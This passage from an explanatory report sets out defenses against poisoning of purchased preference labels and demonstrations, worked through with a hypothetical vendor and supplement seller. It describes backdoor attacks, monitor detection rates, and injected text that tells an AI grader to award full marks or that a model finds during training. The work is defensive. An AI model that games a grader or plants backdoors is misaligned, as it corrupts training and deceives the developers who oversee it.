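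Monitoring meant to protect confidentiality can put it at risk, because screenshots of people at work show the task and often the instructions. A vendor with a large collection of them holds a partial copy of the client's project.

Vendors also seem to monitor annotators most heavily, though annotators can change far less than project managers and data engineers can. Scale AI's notice to its own job applicants mentions background checks as a possibility. For project managers and data engineers, logging every change and requiring a colleague to approve it would probably do more good than a camera and be much less intrusive.

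### Controls that don't depend on trust

Some controls limit what any one person can change, so they work even if the vendor never finds out who is dishonest.

The simplest control is to have one person write each prompt and another rank the answers, which Rando and Tramèr suggested as a defense against their own trigger-word attack. Suppose 5 percent of annotators belong to a group that writes prompts containing the trigger and marks the harmful answer as better. If each annotator both writes and ranks, the group could poison 5 percent of the comparisons, which was enough to put the backdoor into a chatbot. If the vendor instead assigns the ranking to someone else at random, the group ranks only 5 percent of its own prompts, or 0.25 percent of all comparisons. Honest annotators rank the group's other prompts, and most of them mark the safer answer, which teaches the model to ignore the trigger.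 A second person has to read each prompt, and if that adds two minutes to a five-minute task, the labels cost 40 percent more. The control does not protect demonstrations, because one person writes each of them from start to finish.

Assigning tasks at random stops a manipulator from choosing the ones on the subject they care about. This is easy to do for general work but gives little protection when only a few people are qualified, as with the Uzbek questions about medicines.

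Limiting how many demonstrations each person can write helps protect against poisoning. Souly and colleagues' backdoor worked half the time with only about 20 poisoned demonstrations, so a cap of ten per person would force an attacker to find an accomplice or a second account. But with that cap, an order for 100,000 demonstrations would need 10,000 writers. Caps also weaken audits of individual annotators. A cap on each vendor's share does more to protect preference labels, because an attacker seems to need to poison a fixed percentage of them.

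A developer can send the same items to two vendors and compare their labels. This can expose a slanted instruction, an intruder's edits or a dishonest manager, which overlap within one firm would not reliably reveal. If one vendor's annotators favor a political side 60 to 40 and the other's split evenly, the developer would need nearly 400 shared comparisons on politics to have an 80 percent chance of noticing, with a 5 percent risk of a false alarm. If politics makes up 2 percent of the data, a random overlap would have to cover more than 19,000 comparisons to include that many, so choosing the shared items by subject is much cheaper. Each shared item costs twice as much to label, and a second firm gets to see what the developer is working on.

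To sign a delivery, the vendor combines the file's hash with a secret key that only it holds. Anyone can check that the vendor approved exactly this file. Signing takes almost no effort, but it protects the data only from that moment on. If an intruder edits the labels before the vendor signs the file, the signature will be valid even though the labels are wrong. Hashing each item when the annotator submits it avoids this problem, provided the hash goes straight to the developer.

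A provenance record lets a developer who finds one bad item find the others by the same person. This makes every other check more useful, though the record doesn't prevent attacks. It needs only a constant code for each verified person, not a name, so the identity documents can stay with the vendor. Bought accounts weaken the record because one person can work under many codes.

Quarantine keeps a new delivery out of training for a fixed time while the developer checks it. This delays use of the data, and annotators may have no work in the meantime. The wait also gives the developer time to learn of a problem at the vendor. Mercor confirmed its breach eight days after the intruder got in, so a developer that held every delivery for two weeks would still have been holding the data delivered in between.

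If the developer has already trained on a bad batch, it can go back to a version of the model saved before the batch arrived and train again without it. This stops any attack the developer has found, including backdoors that nobody knows how to remove otherwise, but the developer must repeat every later step of training. Using the least trusted data last would leave fewer steps to repeat. But Souly and colleagues found that a backdoor faded during later clean training, so bad data used last may do the most harm if nobody notices it.

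### One delivery, from order to release

Suppose a developer orders 20,000 preference comparisons and 2,000 demonstrations about health from an invented vendor, Larkmoor. No account may write more than ten demonstrations. The people who write prompts do not rank answers, and a second vendor repeats 1,000 of the comparisons. Larkmoor's software sends the developer a hash of every item as soon as an annotator submits it.

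A man who sells a heart supplement called Cardivane has bought 15 Larkmoor accounts. Larkmoor closes five of them in the first week after face checks. He uses the other ten to write 100 demonstrations, 60 of which recommend Cardivane to people with palpitations. The per-person cap fails because Larkmoor counts him as ten people. He can't do much with preference labels, since the comparisons he gets are on random health topics and none of the answers mentions his product.

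An intruder reverses 300 labels in Larkmoor's database after the reviewers have finished. When the delivery arrives, 300 hashes don't match. The developer sets those items aside, asks for the originals and tells Larkmoor that it has a breach. An ordinary audit of 1,000 random labels would almost certainly have missed the reversals, because they would add only seven or eight disputes to the usual 250, and that number varies by about 14 either way by chance.

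During quarantine, a language model reads all 2,000 demonstrations. If it performs as well as the monitor that Lamerton and Roger tested, it flags 24 of the 60 poisoned items and about 39 harmless ones. A reviewer reads the flagged items in a little over five hours, notices the same unfamiliar supplement in 24 of them, and finds the other 36 poisoned items with a text search. Advertising is harder to recognize than the calls for political violence in that experiment, but even a monitor that caught only 5 percent of the poisoned items would have a 95 percent chance of flagging at least one. Finding the rest would then depend on the reviewer being curious enough to search for the supplement's name.

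The developer uses the provenance record to trace the 60 items to ten accounts, and deletes everything those accounts wrote. The record also shows that four of the accounts worked on a spring delivery that the current model has already trained on. The developer finds Cardivane in that delivery too, so it returns to the version saved before the delivery and repeats several weeks of training, which costs far more than all the other controls combined.

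In 400 of the 1,000 comparisons that both vendors ranked, one response tells the user to see a doctor and the other answers the question directly. Larkmoor's annotators prefer the referral 68 percent of the time and the second vendor's 55 percent. Chance would produce a gap this large less than once in 1,000 attempts, but the gap doesn't show which firm is right. When the developer asks, it learns that a team lead at Larkmoor had told annotators that "safe" meant sending the user to a doctor. The lead was sincerely interpreting a vague rule, so the developer rewrites the rule and pays for new rankings.

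The developer releases the rest of the delivery for training. It may still contain a few dishonest labels from people with one account each, and any bias that the two vendors share.

### What official texts ask of labeling suppliers

Official guidance recommends some of these controls but rarely mentions labeling vendors. The closest match is the 2024 guidance on secure development for generative AI from NIST, the US standards agency. It recommends that developers analyze training, fine-tuning and "aligning" data for signs of poisoning, bias and tampering before using it, track where the data came from, and document which data has no known origin. These recommendations cover purchased labels and demonstrations, but they are voluntary, and developers decide what to demand of a vendor. NIST's other relevant publication, *Adversarial Machine Learning* (2025), classifies attacks and possible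 defenses but doesn't set rules for suppliers.

In May 2025 the US National Security Agency, the cybersecurity agency CISA and the FBI published *AI Data Security* with partner agencies in Australia, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. It recommends tracking the origin of data, using hashes to detect changes, and signing each authorized revision. These measures would have caught the intruder at Larkmoor. But its discussion of the data supply chain is mostly about datasets collected from the web, where the typical attacker buys an expired web address and changes what it hosts. Signing would not flag a dishonest label from an annotator, because the annotator is authorized to submit it.

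MITRE's catalogue of attacks mentions labeling services, and its countermeasures include keeping a full history of each dataset's source and modifications. The catalogue helps security teams think of the threat, but following it is voluntary.

The EU AI Act, which is binding, sets rules for high-risk systems such as those that screen job applicants. Article 10 requires suitable practices for managing training data, covering its origin, annotation and labeling, and possible biases. Article 15 requires high-risk systems to withstand attempts by "unauthorised third parties" to alter them, and calls for measures against data poisoning where appropriate. An annotator with a valid account is arguably an authorized third party, though the clause on poisoning doesn't specify who the attacker must be. Both articles apply to the company that provides the system, which would have to pass these duties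 on to its vendor by contract. A general chatbot isn't automatically high-risk, but providers of general-purpose models have separate duties, including documenting where their training data came from and how they curated it.

Research on AI security has a similar gap. In *Surveying the Operational Cybersecurity and Supply Chain Threat Landscape*, Smith and Ingram (2025) of Sandia National Laboratories warn that relying on public and commercial datasets leaves AI developers especially exposed to supply chain attacks and insiders. They recommend checksums or digital signatures for downloaded pretrained models but give no comparable advice for purchased data.

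None of these texts appears to call for separate prompt writers and rankers, caps, or overlap between vendors. They also don't seem to require a vendor to tell its clients when someone may have altered their data, as opposed to copying it. A developer can put these terms in a contract, and the largest buyers have enough leverage to insist on them.

### Whether AI graders remove the risk

Developers can avoid many of the problems with human graders, such as bribery, boredom and sold accounts, by having a model do the judging. Anthropic did this in 2022 with a method called Constitutional AI, in which a model used a list of written principles to compare answers for harmlessness.

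AI labels are also easier to verify than human ones. The developer can save the grader and its instructions, run it again and compare the new labels with the stored ones. Suppose the grader agrees with itself 99 percent of the time and someone later reverses 1 percent of the stored labels. Regrading about 800 items would usually reveal the change. With human annotators who disagree on a quarter of the items, the developer would need about 46,500 second labels to detect it.

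Rerunning an AI grader can't reveal a fault in the grader, because it would make the same mistake again. One annotator among a thousand affects 0.1 percent of the labels, while one sentence in a grader's instructions can affect all of them. A single model's consistent errors also don't cancel out the way different people's careless errors tend to.

AI graders often learn partly from human labels, which can be tampered with. The reward model that Rando and Tramèr poisoned, for example, was an AI grader. People also still write most of the rubrics, and a contractor can put a bad criterion in one. Text in the answer being graded can also manipulate an AI grader, for example by telling it to award full marks. During reinforcement learning, the model being trained might discover such tricks on its own.

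Replacing annotators with AI graders mostly shifts the risk of tampering from the annotators to the grader. It should greatly reduce the threat from an individual annotator with a grievance or a bought account, but an attacker who gained access to the grader would benefit more. The developer would need to vet the people who choose the grader, write its instructions and approve the rubrics, perhaps a few dozen in all. It probably employs most of them, and it can log and review their changes far more easily than the work of ten thousand contractors.
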